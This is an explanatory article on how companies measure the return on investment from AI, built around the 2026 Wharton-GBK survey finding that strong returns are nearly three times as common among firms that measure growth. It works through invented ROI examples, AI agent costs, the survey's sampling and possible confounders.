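# The 2026 Wharton-GBK Study of AI Returns and Growth Measurement

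## What return on investment means for AI, and how companies measure it

In October 2026 Wharton Human-AI Research, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, and the market research firm GBK Collective published *The Adaptive Advantage*, a survey of how large American companies use artificial intelligence (AI). Among respondents who judge AI by growth, 35% report strong returns, compared with 13% of those who judge it by efficiency alone, according to the study's press release, *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (Business Wire, 2026).

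The gap matters because many companies are spending on AI without knowing what it earns them. Businesses have put billions of dollars into AI tools for their workers, but executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that most have yet to work out what to do next. TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) reports that, according to the research firm Gartner, 3% of organisations get cost savings from AI productivity, while 85% plan to spend more. If measuring growth really made strong returns nearly three times as common, it would be one of the cheapest ways to improve them, since it takes some analysts' time and no new software. But the link could also run the other way, because companies that already earn well from AI may be more likely to measure growth.

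### The formula and the two kinds of measure

Return on investment (ROI) is the gain from a project minus its cost, divided by its cost:

ROI = (gain − cost) ÷ cost

A project that costs $100 and brings in $120 has an ROI of 20%. An ROI of zero means the project broke even, and minus 100% means the company lost everything it put in.

Most of the difficulty in measuring AI's ROI is deciding what counts as a gain. Efficiency measures, such as hours saved, cost per task, or spending on outside contractors, track whether a company does the same work with less. Growth measures, such as revenue, new customers, or sales of new products, track whether it gains business. Neither kind is an ROI by itself, because hours must be converted into money and the cost of earning revenue must be subtracted. A manager can also report strong returns in a survey without having calculated ROI.

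Efficiency is still a more common aim for AI than growth, but growth is catching up. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 11,749 white-collar workers for *AI at Work* (2026), and 78% said their organisation was rolling out AI tools to raise productivity, up from 72% a year earlier. The share who said their organisation was using AI to build new products or business models rose from 22% to 42%.

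### An invented example

In a made-up example, a company pays $1m a year for a customer-service AI that drafts replies. Staff handle each enquiry faster and save 20,000 hours over the year. The finance department values an hour at $60, which covers wages, benefits and a desk. The gain is therefore $1.2m, and the ROI is 20%.

The company has not received that $1.2m, however. Saved hours turn into money only if the company cuts overtime, leaves a vacancy open, employs fewer people, or moves staff to other work that someone pays for. If it does this for half the hours, the gain drops to $0.6m and the ROI to minus 40%, even though the AI performs just as well. At $60 an hour, the company would have to turn five in every six saved hours into money to break even.

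Now suppose that better service also keeps customers who would otherwise have left, and that they bring in $3m of revenue over the year. The company's margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of supplying customers, is 30%. The retained customers therefore add $0.9m of profit, which raises the total gain to $1.5m and the ROI to 50%.

| What the company counts as gain | Gain | ROI on a cost of $1.0m |
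|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 hours at $60 | $1.2m | 20% |
| Only the 10,000 hours that became lower costs or other paid work | $0.6m | −40% |
| Those 10,000 hours, plus the profit on $3m of revenue | $1.5m | 50% |
| Those 10,000 hours, plus the whole $3m (a mistake) | $3.6m | 260% |

The last row shows why only the profit margin on revenue has to be counted. Supplying those customers costs the company $2.1m, which it would not have spent if they had left. A dollar of cost saved adds a dollar to profit before tax, but a dollar of revenue here adds only 30 cents, so counting both in full makes growth look far better than it is. The margin should also be specific to this business and exclude costs, such as head-office rent, that would stay the same if these customers left. Including a share of those costs would understate what the company gained by keeping the customers.

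The correction can change how published estimates compare. In March, Fortune (2026) described a model by Wharton and the consulting firm Accenture of a real $60 billion company, without specifying whether that figure was the company's value or its turnover. The model covers AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. It estimates that the agents could add about $6 billion a year in revenue once fully in place, alongside $1.7 billion a year in productivity gains. The revenue gain appears more than three times as large. But at the invented company's 30% margin, which is not the real company's figure, $6 billion of revenue would yield $1.8 billion of profit, about the same as the productivity gains.

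In this example, a company that counts only hours will report a return of 20%, or minus 40% if it is strict, but the same system yields 50% when the company also counts customers. This matters for the Wharton-GBK comparison because adding a growth measure can raise the return a company reports without changing its actual return.

### Why saved time is easy to count and hard to turn into profit

Within weeks of introducing AI, a manager can measure the hours it saves by asking staff or comparing how long an enquiry took before and after, without help from the accounts department. The reported savings tend to be large. In BCG's survey, 42% of frontline employees (white-collar staff who manage nobody) who use AI regularly report saving at least a full workday every week. The figure for senior leaders is 60%.

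It is much less clear how people use the day. BCG found that 66% of those frontline users get little or no guidance on how to spend the time, and 58% do not put it into more strategic work. The firm concludes that saved time "leaks out of the organization" unless someone tracks it and reinvests it. These figures call for some caution because they are workers' own estimates and BCG sells the kind of reorganisation it recommends. Less strategic work can also be useful. For example, clearing a backlog of complaints helps, though the benefit would be very hard to find in the company's profits.

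Some of the hours may not really be saved. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, surveyed 3,200 business leaders and found that nearly 40% of the time AI saves is spent fixing the AI's work, according to The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week*. Losing 40% would leave the invented company with 12,000 hours, worth $0.72m. Its ROI would be minus 28% even if it turned every remaining hour into money.

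Forecasts by people who favour AI agents allow for part of this problem. In the Wharton and Accenture model of the $60 billion company, roughly a third of the productivity gains by 2028 are "capacity freed", meaning working hours with no direct cost saving attached. *The age of co-intelligence* (2026), an Accenture report, argues that the real payoff comes when leaders redirect this capacity towards expansion and new products. This is advice rather than a measurement, but it shows how the two kinds of measure can be connected. The invented company, for example, might have its service staff spend their spare 10,000 hours calling customers whose contracts are about to run out. It could then count either the value of those hours or the profit from the renewals, but counting both would count the same gain twice.

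Company disclosures also suggest that AI often saves time but rarely produces financial gains. The AI-Driven Enterprise Institute looked at nearly 17,000 AI projects at companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms and found that companies reported a financial result, such as lower costs or new revenue, for 3% of them. Stoller (2026), in *Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix to true AI*, adds that the share is about 2.5% among the 479 projects naming the AI developer Anthropic or its model Claude, and that most of the benefit described is time. These low shares are limited evidence of failure, because a company may keep good results private or may never have calculated them.

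The same article has a case in which efficiency did reach the accounts. The pizza chain Domino's now spends $20 to $30 a week on AI agents that track competitors' prices and promotions, where it used to pay an outside consulting team thousands of dollars a month. Nobody has to put a value on an hour here, since a bill has stopped arriving. (The figures come from Brainbase Labs, the supplier that runs the agents, so they probably show the case at its best.)

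### Why growth comes later and is harder to credit to AI

The ROI formula doesn't include time, so the result depends heavily on when a company calculates it. Some gains are slow to appear because customers on yearly contracts decide only once a year whether to stay, and new products take months to build and longer to sell. *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (PYMNTS Intelligence, 2026) reports that large firms are raising their AI spending despite a payback period, the time until gains cover the outlay, of five to six years. If a project costs $5m at the start and earns $1m a year, its ROI is minus 80% after the first year and reaches zero only after the fifth. A company that reviews its projects every twelve months might well cancel this one and keep another that saves many hours but no money.

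Deciding how much of a gain to attribute to the AI is harder still. The invented company counted $3m of revenue from customers who would have left without the AI, but it cannot observe what they would have done. They may have stayed because the company cut its prices that year or because a rival did badly. If the AI accounts for only a third of the $3m, the profit from growth is $0.3m, the total gain is $0.9m, and the ROI is minus 10%. To break even, the AI has to account for about 44% of the revenue. A single judgement, often made by the people who bought the system, can therefore change the result from a large loss to a large return. A company can replace that judgement with evidence by giving the AI to randomly chosen teams and comparing their results with those of the other teams.

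Few companies seem able to make that judgement well. The Agile Brand Guide's *Bridging the AI Efficiency Divide* (2026) cites a survey of marketing chiefs by the software vendor Comviva, in which 90% of organisations had increased their AI investment over two years but only 12% could rigorously measure the revenue it generates. A vendor has reasons to publicise such a gap, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

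Companies also report growth less often than savings. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, cites a January 2026 study by the consulting firm Deloitte in which 40% of respondents saw cost savings from AI and 20% saw revenue improve. AI may be better at cutting costs than at raising revenue, or growth may be equally common but take longer to arrive or be harder to trace to AI. The Deloitte figures cover all kinds of AI, including older machine learning, and do not show how large the improvements were.

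### The cost side

Cost appears twice in the ROI formula, and companies may understand it no better than they understand the gain. On 16 November, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton-Accenture Agentic Cost Framework (WAcX)* (2026) presented a model, built by Wharton and Accenture, for estimating what AI agents cost to set up and run. The researchers started with more than 18,000 tasks and work activities in 923 occupations. They removed those that depend too much on dealing with people or on physical activity, which left 11,339 that an agent could take on. They scored each of these for complexity, based on the number of dependent steps, the legal and audit rules that apply, the computer systems involved, and the amount and sensitivity of the data.

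Gerut (2026), in *Most work doesn’t need the Ferrari of AI, Wharton and Accenture find*, reports that more than 90% of these tasks were routine enough for cheaper AI models. In each of 19 industries, only 6% to 11% of the work that agents could do typically needs a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable and expensive available. Study co-author Eric Bradlow of Wharton thinks most companies nonetheless run everything on their most sophisticated model. This is his opinion, as the study classified tasks and did not audit what companies buy. When Accenture made a mid-priced model the default in one of its working environments, a large share of employees still picked the most powerful one, which gives his view some support.

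AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text or other data that a model processes, and prices differ widely between models. In early July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost about $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, compared with $0.20 and $1.25 for an earlier lightweight model, according to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026). GPT-5.5 was therefore about 25 times as expensive. Accenture says one of its internal platforms, which sends each task to a suitable model, runs at roughly a sixth of the frontier price, though on hardware the firm owns.

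Savings of that size could make a weak project profitable. If the invented company spends half of its $1.0m on model charges and cuts those charges to a sixth without any loss of quality, its total cost falls to about $0.58m. The 10,000 hours that became real money, worth $0.6m, then give an ROI of about 3% instead of minus 40%, not counting any gains from customers.

For a company with 100,000 employees running 35 agents, the Wharton and Accenture estimates range from about $155m over five years in health care to about $520m in insurance, or roughly $310 to $1,040 per employee per year. Bradlow expects total bills to keep rising even as each task gets cheaper, because companies keep finding more for AI to do. Bradlow and James Crowley, a co-author at Accenture, recommend an "AI P&L", a profit and loss statement that compares the running cost of AI with the value it generates.

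## What the 2026 Wharton-GBK study asked and found

The Wharton-GBK study bases its figures on questionnaire answers, not profit and loss statements. It came out on 13 October 2026 as the fourth yearly round, or wave, of a series that began in 2023. The 1,416 respondents are either leaders (managers, directors, vice presidents and top executives) or entry-level and mid-level employees. This wave was the first to compare the two groups, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026).

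The researchers group their results under three "markers" of a company that adapts well to AI. The first, proving value, covers returns and how companies measure them. The second, workflow transformation, covers how far AI has changed how people work. The third, organisational alignment, covers how a company organises itself around AI.

### Who ran the study and what they sell

Stefano Puntoni, Prasanna Tambe and Jeremy Korst led the study. Puntoni is a professor of marketing at Wharton, and Tambe is a professor of operations, information and decisions there. They co-direct Wharton Human-AI Research. Korst founded and runs Mindspan Labs, an AI consultancy that also helps start new ventures. In *‘The amazement is kind of wearing off a little bit’*, Lichtenberg (2026) also describes Korst as a Wharton lecturer and a partner at GBK.

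Wharton Human-AI Research sponsored the previous wave of the survey, and GBK did the research and analysis (Korst and Puntoni 2025, *Accountable Acceleration*). GBK led the first wave in 2023 with Puntoni, and the two organisations have run the study jointly since 2024.

GBK Collective sells market research. It surveys customers, divides them into segments, tracks how people see a brand, and tests product ideas and advertising messages. In February 2026 it described itself as a consultancy in marketing strategy, consumer behaviour and analytics whose clients included Fortune 500 brands. A company that judges AI by new customers or sales has more use for this kind of research than one that judges it by hours saved, so GBK stands to gain a little if readers believe the headline result. Korst has a more direct interest through Mindspan Labs, an AI consultancy, because such firms get work when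 companies decide they need help changing how they operate.

Tambe is spending a sabbatical doing economic research at OpenAI, which sells AI to the kind of company in the survey. Puntoni, who teaches AI and marketing strategy to executives and students, has no such obvious commercial tie. A well-known survey probably helps with that teaching, but most business professors who publish on a popular subject benefit in the same way.

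Wharton and GBK have close ties, so Wharton's part in the study is not an independent check on GBK's. According to GBK Collective, Eric Bradlow, who worked on the Wharton and Accenture cost model, is a co-founder of the firm and Wharton's vice dean of AI and analytics. When the firm adopted its name, it explained that the letters stand for its partners Greenwood, Bradlow and Korst. Wharton Human-AI Research is part of the school's AI & Analytics Initiative.

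These interests give more reason to question the study's emphasis than its numbers. The researchers published several results that a seller of AI services might prefer to leave out, including the low share of leaders with strong returns and employees' doubts about their training. But they put growth measurement in the headline, even though they found a bigger gap between companies with one approved AI platform and companies still experimenting. They may simply have thought the growth measurement result was more useful to managers.

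### Whom the survey reached

The previous wave of the series, in 2025, was a 15-minute online questionnaire for senior decision-makers in departments such as human resources, IT, legal, marketing, operations and finance. Their companies had at least 1,000 employees and more than $50m in revenue. About 800 people took part between 26 June and 11 July 2025. The researchers again describe the 2026 respondents as working at "enterprises", so they probably kept a similar minimum size, and the results may not hold for a firm of fifty people.

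About 800 people also took part in 2024. If the 2026 wave has a similar number of leaders, the other 600 or so respondents are employees. In random samples of that size, chance would typically move a result by about 3 percentage points either way for leaders and 4 for employees. Differences of 15 or 20 points between the two groups would be much too large to attribute to chance. However, people who answer a questionnaire about AI are not a random sample, and may well be more interested in AI than colleagues who ignore the invitation.

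The leaders also seem to be a very senior group. Lichtenberg gives one result, about how leaders' jobs have changed, for three sets of people: 72% for all leaders, 63% for managers and directors, and 82% for vice presidents and above. If the researchers did not weight the answers, the share of leaders who are vice presidents or above must be:

(72 − 63) ÷ (82 − 63) = 47%

The published percentages are rounded, so the true share could be from about 42% to 53%. Even the low end is far higher than in a normal company, which has many more managers than vice presidents.

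Rank matters because senior people tend to be more positive about AI. In the 2025 wave, 81% of vice presidents and above believed returns were positive, compared with 69% of mid-level managers. If the same 12-point difference held in 2026 and only 10% of the leaders sampled had been vice presidents or above, about 76% would have reported positive returns, instead of the published 80%. This correction is small, but it could be larger for the share reporting strong returns if senior leaders' enthusiasm shows up mainly in the most favourable answer.

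### Proving value

According to Business Wire, 80% of leaders report positive returns from AI, including 28% who report strongly positive returns. That leaves 52% who chose a weaker positive answer and 20% who did not report a positive return. The 20% may include leaders who lost money on AI, broke even, or don't know yet.

"Strongly positive" is a judgement with no fixed amount attached. One finance director might call a 20% return strong because the company had expected 5%, while another might call it weak because the same money would have earned 30% in a new warehouse. If people's standards vary at random, the differences even out over hundreds of answers, and comparisons between groups are still informative. But a comparison is biased if one group is systematically easier to please, as executives who argued for an AI project might be.

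The headline comparison, 35% against 13%, is between people who measure growth and people who measure only efficiency. Those who measure growth may well count saved hours too, so the comparison doesn't show how companies would do if they stopped measuring efficiency.

It is also unclear whether the two groups consist of companies or departments, because the press release attributes the percentages to "companies" in its list of findings and to "departments" in a picture caption. If respondents answered for their departments, one company could appear in both groups. Its sales director, whose department has revenue to measure, could be in the growth group, while its chief lawyer, whose department usually has none, could be in the efficiency group.

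Profit is hard to classify as a measure of either growth or efficiency, because it rises when a company sells more and also when it sells the same amount at lower cost. In the 2025 wave, leaders reported tracking ROI measures that included profitability, workforce productivity and throughput (the amount of work completed in a given time). Productivity and throughput are closer to efficiency. If a profit target counts as a growth measure, the 35% group will include some companies that use AI only to cut costs.

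Leaders are not especially enthusiastic about AI. Lichtenberg reports that 62% of them use it every day and 59% are optimistic about it, but only 51% are excited, while 44% are cautious and 25% are sceptical. (These add up to well over 100%, so people could evidently pick more than one.) Excitement has fallen since 2025 even though daily use has risen, which Tambe attributes to the technology moving faster than organisations can keep up with. The figures are mildly reassuring about the quality of the answers on returns, because many of the 80% who reported a positive return must have done so without being excited about AI.

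### Workflow transformation

AI agents are now common in these companies, but most companies limit their autonomy. Of the respondents, 67% use agents to complete tasks or run workflows, 28% say AI is fully embedded in core processes, and 17% let agents act autonomously.

The three stages are quite different in practice. A claims handler at an insurance company who asks an agent to summarise a long file is using an agent, but the company still processes claims as it always did. AI becomes part of a core process if the agent receives every new claim first, sorts it and drafts a decision for a person to approve. The agent acts autonomously if it pays small claims without waiting for approval.

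If all three percentages refer to the same set of respondents, only about a quarter of those who use agents let them act autonomously. At the other companies, people presumably still start, check or approve much of the work, and the time they spend reduces the return. The share with fully embedded AI and the share of leaders with strong returns are both 28%, but the two groups could overlap completely or not at all.

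Checking AI's work has become a large part of leaders' jobs. In the result Lichtenberg breaks down by rank, 72% of leaders say their focus has shifted from producing work to managing what AI produces. Tambe thinks people have paid too much attention to what agents can do and too little to verifying what they have done. Verification becomes harder when an agent's work crosses several departments, since a reviewer in one may not be able to judge the rest.

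People may also check AI output badly. Korst pointed to research by Gideon Nave and Steven Shaw of Wharton on "cognitive surrender", where a reviewer stops examining the AI's answer and just approves it. Companies have not settled who is responsible for mistakes that get through. Careless checking also makes early returns hard to interpret, because it costs less than careful checking. A company whose staff approve everything in seconds will look more profitable than one whose staff read each draft, until a mistake proves expensive.

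### Organisational alignment

Two results about how companies organise AI show larger gaps in returns than the headline result does. Among companies with a Chief AI Officer, whose designated job is to oversee the company's use of AI, 58% report strong returns, compared with 24% of those that gave the task to an existing executive. Among companies with one approved AI platform, 50% report strong returns, compared with 9% of those still experimenting.

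| Group with more strong returns | Share | Group with fewer strong returns | Share | Gap | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures growth | 35% | Measures efficiency alone | 13% | 22 points | 2.7 |
| Has a designated Chief AI Officer | 58% | Existing executive oversees AI | 24% | 34 points | 2.4 |
| Has one approved AI platform | 50% | Still experimenting | 9% | 41 points | 5.6 |

Growth measurement has the smallest gap of the three in percentage points, and its ratio is less than half that of the platform result. Adding the three together as separate advantages would be a mistake, because a company that takes AI seriously is likely to appoint someone to run it, settle on a platform and measure more of the results. The same companies may therefore account for much of all three gaps.

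The platform result is probably the easiest to explain without assuming that a single platform helps. A company that is still experimenting is still working out how to use AI, and few companies earn strong returns from a tool they are still choosing. Companies with several approved platforms would be a better comparison for those with one, because they have also finished choosing.

The Chief AI Officer result may depend on fewer than 100 of the 800 leaders in the sample. Across all leaders, 28% report strong returns. If every leader's company had either a designated officer or an existing executive in charge of AI, only about 12% of leaders could work at companies with a designated officer, because a larger share would pull the average above 28%. In a group that small, chance alone could move the 58% by about 10 points either way. The group could be larger if many companies have nobody in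 charge of AI and rarely see strong returns, but it could not exceed 48% of leaders, even if nobody else reported strong returns.

In 2025, Korst and Puntoni reported Chief AI Officer roles in 60% of enterprises, which is hard to reconcile with that ceiling unless the definitions differ. The most likely explanation is that the 60% included existing executives who had taken on the role, who are a separate group in the 2026 comparison.

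It is also unclear how a Chief AI Officer would produce higher returns. IBM (2026), which sells AI software and consulting, concluded in a November study of such officers that they are well placed to see where AI creates value but that few control the investment decisions needed to act on it. If that is also true of the companies in the Wharton-GBK survey, most of the officers can't have raised returns by moving money to better projects. They might still help by stopping two departments from building the same thing. They might also raise reported returns without changing actual ones, because part of the job is to collect good results and tell colleagues about them.

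### Where leaders and employees disagree

Leaders are more likely than employees to say AI has significantly changed workflows (73% vs. 58%). The gap is wider on training, where 78% of leaders believe employees receive adequate AI training, but only 56% of employees agree.

Leaders and employees could both be right about whether AI has changed workflows. If AI has changed four of a department's ten workflows, the director, who is responsible for all ten, can reasonably say that it has significantly changed how the department works, while an employee who spends the day on one of the other six can reasonably say that it hasn't. Leaders also plan these changes and may count one as finished when the company announces it, weeks or months before anyone works differently.

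Training is harder to explain this way, because employees know what training they have had and whether it was enough for their work, while leaders mostly know what the company offers. A director who sees that 100% of employees completed a mandatory one-hour video might be satisfied, even if the video was almost no use to them. Unless the leaders in the survey work at companies with better training than the employees do, many of them overestimate it. This is a reason to treat their other favourable answers, including those on returns, with some caution.

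Because of AI, 24% of respondents expect fewer entry-level hires and 14% expect fewer executive roles, while 82% say AI helps newer employees contribute faster. The two views are compatible. If a new graduate becomes useful in three months instead of six, a company can get the same work from fewer graduates, or it can decide that graduates are now better value and hire more.

The 24% also doesn't show that entry-level hiring will fall overall, because other respondents may expect it to grow. In the 2025 wave, 17% of leaders expected to hire fewer interns, but 49% expected to hire more.

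Managers and directors worry least about losing skills. Among them, 32% worry that their own skills or thinking are declining because of AI, compared with 46% of employees and 48% of vice presidents and above. Vice presidents are also more likely than managers to have moved from producing work to managing AI's output, so they may worry because they practise less. That doesn't explain the worry among employees, who presumably still do much of the hands-on work. These figures measure people's fears about themselves, and a test of what they can do without AI might give very different results.

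### A second survey of the same gap

Asana, a work management software company, found a similar gap between leaders and workers when it surveyed 300 executives and 700 knowledge workers between 31 July and 12 August 2026. Respondents gave their organisations a score out of 100 for using AI effectively and turning it into measurable results. Executives gave an average of 75.2 and workers 58.2, according to Human Resources Director's *Leaders see AI success, workers see friction* (2026).

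The gap was 22.5 points in organisations with 1,000 or more employees and 11.6 points in smaller ones. The larger figure is more comparable to the Wharton-GBK results because that study covers large companies. The comparison is still inexact, because Asana compared workers with executives, while the Wharton-GBK study also counts ordinary managers as leaders.

Larger organisations seem to find it harder to use AI well. Half of their respondents described AI as organisation-wide or fully embedded, compared with 42% at smaller organisations. Yet the larger organisations scored lower overall, 61.7 against 64.9, and lower on all ten aspects that Asana measured. One of the widest differences was in how well AI fits into existing workflows. James Tidey, who leads Asana's AI sales strategy, says this is because people in small firms often sit next to the colleagues who share their workflow and know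 how it runs. His explanation is plausible, but Asana has an interest in it because it sells a product for coordinating work across departments.

Executives may also know less about how their staff use AI than they believe. In the Asana survey, 61% of executives said that leadership has full visibility into day-to-day use, but only 36% of workers agreed. 72% of executives also said that employees use AI tools the company has not approved, so at least 33% must have said both. Many of these executives seem likely to have only a general idea of how their staff use AI, although they could be well informed about the unapproved tools and tolerate them.

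The results resemble those of the Wharton-GBK study, where most leaders report some return and few report a strong one. In Asana's survey, 91% of respondents reported at least one measurable improvement from AI over the past year, but the average was only 3.1 out of ten areas. Asana classed 22% as "AI Executors", which requires improvements in at least four areas and advanced adoption or readiness. Training again differed, with 59% of workers at these organisations reporting comprehensive training, compared with 29% at those Asana calls "AI Adopters". Since good results are part of the definition of an AI Executor, we can't tell from this whether the training came before the results or whether successful organisations could afford more of it.

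Tidey divides the gains from AI differently from the Wharton-GBK study. "Blue money" is saved time, such as an email that takes seconds to draft. "Green money" is higher revenue, lower costs or less risk. The money Domino's no longer spends on consultants is green money, even though the saving is an efficiency gain. If Tidey's distinction matters more, companies might benefit as much from checking whether saved hours lower their costs as from starting to measure growth.

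Executives in Asana's survey were 19 percentage points more likely than workers to report revenue growth from AI. They may be better informed, because they see sales figures that most workers don't, or they may be more optimistic. Respondents' seniority could also explain part of the difference between 35% and 13% in the Wharton-GBK study, if senior people are more likely both to know of a growth measure and to call returns strong.

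## What the 35 percent versus 13 percent comparison can show

The 35% figure is 2.7 times the 13% figure, or "nearly 3X" in the Business Wire headline. That ratio sounds more impressive than the gap of 22 percentage points because 13% is a low starting point. Even among people who measure growth, 65% don't report strong returns.

The published shares also give a rough idea of how many leaders measure growth. Across all leaders, 28% report strong returns. If every leader belongs to one of the two groups, and *w* is the share who measure growth, then:

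35*w* + 13(1 − *w*) = 28

This gives *w* = 15 ÷ 22, or 68%. Because the published percentages are rounded, *w* could be anywhere from 64% to 73%. The estimate could be further off if some leaders measure neither growth nor efficiency, or if the 35% and 13% include employees, whom the 28% leaves out.

If the estimate is about right, most of these companies already measure growth, as the headline recommends, which limits how much the advice could achieve. If the others began to measure it and then did as well as those that already do, the share of leaders with strong returns would rise from 28% to 35%, and about two-thirds would still not have them.

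### How much of the gap could be chance

A share of 68% would put about 545 of roughly 800 leaders in the growth group and 255 in the efficiency group. For illustration, take random samples of 500 and 250. The standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in the gap, is:

√(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 500 + 0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 250) = 0.030, or 3 points

The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, so the gap is 22 points plus or minus 6. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap this large, even if the researchers had picked the most striking of a hundred comparisons.

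The "nearly three times" ratio is much less certain, with a range of about 1.9 to 3.8. It depends heavily on the efficiency group's 13%, which is only about 33 of 250 people. If another 13 people in that group had chosen the most favourable answer, the ratio would have been 1.9.

These margins assume a random sample of respondents who answer independently. If several respondents work at the same company, their answers would tend to be similar, and the real margins would be wider. A larger sample would reduce the effect of chance, but it wouldn't show why the two groups differ.

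### What the respondents were rating

A survey like this can define a return loosely, as the 2025 questionnaire did. Korst and Puntoni asked respondents to judge their organisation's return on generative AI "based on internal conversations with colleagues and senior leadership". The top answer was "significantly positive", with the examples "clear financial returns or major operational improvements", so a respondent could choose it without any evidence that AI had earned money. Puntoni told Knowledge at Wharton that the 2025 survey gives "a very good sense for the vibe", which seems a fair description of what such a question measures.

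If the 2026 wave kept similar wording, the returns, like the headline, could refer to either companies or departments. A sales director might have described how the sales department measures AI and then rated the return for the whole company, including the AI in its warehouses. One department's choice of measure could have little effect on a return that broad. In that case, the 22-point gap would more likely come from differences between the companies or between the people answering.

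The gap has five plausible explanations. They can all be partly true, but they have different implications for a company deciding what to measure.

### Growth measures may steer money to better uses

The headline suggests this explanation. A company might have enough money to continue only one of two AI projects, each costing $1m a year. The first drafts internal reports and saves hours worth $1.3m on paper, but only $0.5m of that turns into lower costs or other paid work. The second reminds customers to renew their contracts. It saves no hours but adds $1.4m of profit. If the company counts only hours saved, it will keep the first project and lose $0.5m a year. Counting the profit from renewals as well would show that the second project has an ROI of 40%.

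If this explanation is right, measuring growth improves returns by changing a company's funding decisions. Companies that start measuring it would close some projects, expand others, and see better returns afterwards. A company that adds a growth measure but keeps funding the same projects in the same way would have no reason to expect its actual returns to improve.

Better measurement would do little for a company where nobody can act on the results, and many companies have trouble doing so. IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026) covers 1,667 executives responsible for AI across 33 countries and territories. Only 29% say their organisations quickly adjust decisions and resources when results show an opportunity to do better, while 40% say that people discuss such decisions but then delay them. Just 18% have full control over AI investment.

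### Good returns may lead companies to measure growth

Reverse causation means the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. A company whose AI has clearly helped to win customers has a good reason to start reporting revenue from AI, since the figure will help its managers ask for a larger budget. If AI has only improved its meeting notes, a company has no AI revenue to report and will probably keep counting hours.

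The survey figures fit this explanation just as well. If 68% of leaders measure growth, as estimated, then about 85% of those with strong returns do so, compared with about 62% of those without. Suppose every company starts by measuring efficiency alone and waits to see how its AI performs. If 85% of the successful companies and 62% of the others then add a growth measure, a survey will find strong returns in about 35% of the growth group and 13% of the efficiency group, even though measuring growth has no effect on returns. This only requires success to make companies somewhat more likely to adopt a growth measure, which seems plausible.

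Some evidence suggests that success affects how companies manage AI. In 2025, Korst and Puntoni found budgets shifting from one-off pilots towards programmes that had already performed well. Finance departments generally ask more questions about large programmes than about small trials, so large programmes are likely to end up with more measures.

If reverse causation explains the gap, returns should improve before companies adopt growth measures. The Wharton-GBK series can't test this because it is a repeated cross-section, which surveys a new sample in each wave instead of following the same companies. The researchers could partly address this by asking respondents when their companies began measuring growth, although respondents may not remember the dates accurately.

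### A third factor may produce both

A confounder is a third factor that influences both things being compared, so they can be correlated even if neither causes the other. AI maturity is an obvious candidate. A department that moved from trials to routine use two years ago has had time both to earn a return and to develop measures beyond hours saved.

Some invented numbers show that maturity could produce the whole result. Suppose that 45% of mature departments and 5% of immature ones report strong returns, whatever they measure. Suppose also that 75% of the growth group is mature, but only 20% of the efficiency group. The shares with strong returns are then:

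Growth group: (0.75 × 45%) + (0.25 × 5%) = 35%

Efficiency group: (0.20 × 45%) + (0.80 × 5%) = 13%

These figures match the published ones exactly, yet an immature department that started measuring growth would still have only a 5% chance of strong returns.

A confounder creates a gap equal to its effect on returns multiplied by the difference in how common it is between the two groups. In the example, that is 40 points × 0.55 = 22 points. The same calculation shows how much more common a real characteristic would have to be in one group than in the other to produce the whole gap. The first three rows of the table use the 2025 wave, where "strong" means the answer "significantly positive", and the last two use the 2026 wave.

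| Characteristic | Shares with strong returns | Difference | How much more common it must be in the growth group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology or telecoms company, compared with retail | 49% and 25% | 24 points | 92 points |
| Vice president or above, compared with manager or director | 45% and 27% | 18 points | Impossible (over 100) |
| Revenue under $250m, compared with $2bn or more | 41% and 26% | 15 points | Impossible (over 100) |
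| One approved AI platform, compared with still experimenting | 50% and 9% | 41 points | 54 points |
| Designated Chief AI Officer, compared with existing executive | 58% and 24% | 34 points | 65 points |

Seniority alone can't explain the 22-point gap. Even if everyone in the growth group were a vice president or above and everyone in the efficiency group were a manager or director, the 2025 figures would produce a gap of only 18 points. If the share of vice presidents and above differed by a more realistic 30 points between the groups, the gap would be about 5 points. Company size has even less effect, and industry could explain the gap only if nearly everyone in one group worked in technology and nearly everyone in the other worked in retail.

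The platform result makes maturity a more plausible explanation for the gap. Its 41-point difference is close to the 40 points in the invented example. But to account for all 22 points, a single platform would have to be 54 points more common in the growth group than in the efficiency group (75% versus 21%, for example), which is a very uneven split. If it were 25 points more common, it would account for about 10 of the 22 points. Having a single platform is also only a rough sign of maturity, and a better measure might account for more. Maturity therefore seems likely to explain a substantial part of the gap, but less likely to explain all of it.

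The researchers could check this with their existing data by looking only at people in mature departments and comparing those who measure growth with those who measure only efficiency. In the invented example, both shares would be 45%. The test would be fairly weak, though, because only 50 of the 250 people in the efficiency group would be in mature departments, and chance could move their result by 14 points either way.

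The type of department is another possible confounder, because different work calls for different measures. PYMNTS's *Monday.com and Airbnb Are Putting Numbers Behind AI's ROI* (2026) reports that Monday.com, a software company, attributes 17% of its new revenue to AI, while Airbnb says its AI assistant has cut support costs by 16% per booking. Both measures are sensible, because a sales team mainly brings in money and a support team mainly spends it. If AI earns higher returns in sales, the growth group will have better returns even if no department would gain from changing its measure.

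The 2025 wave gives some evidence that departments measure different things. Among respondents whose organisations measured AI's ROI, 57% of those in operations tracked throughput or efficiency gains, compared with 30% in marketing and sales. The shares tracking profits or losses from AI were much closer, at 44% and 48%. The list of nine measures did not specifically include revenue, new customers or new products, so these data don't show how far growth measurement depends on the department. Comparing sales departments only with other sales departments would be more informative.

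### Counting more benefits raises the recorded return

In the earlier customer-service example, adding the profit from retained customers raised the ROI from minus 40% to 50%, even though the system stayed the same. The growth group may have higher recorded returns for the same reason.

If this explanation is right, a company's recorded return will rise as soon as it adds the new measure, before it changes any of its projects. The two groups will also earn similar profits from AI, although the efficiency group won't know about some of its profits. Company accounts could help test the prediction about profits, but survey answers can't.

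The higher figure may well be more accurate. If AI keeps customers from leaving, a company that counts only hours underestimates its return and may cancel a profitable system. Measuring growth would then be good advice, but mainly because the company would learn what it already earns from AI.

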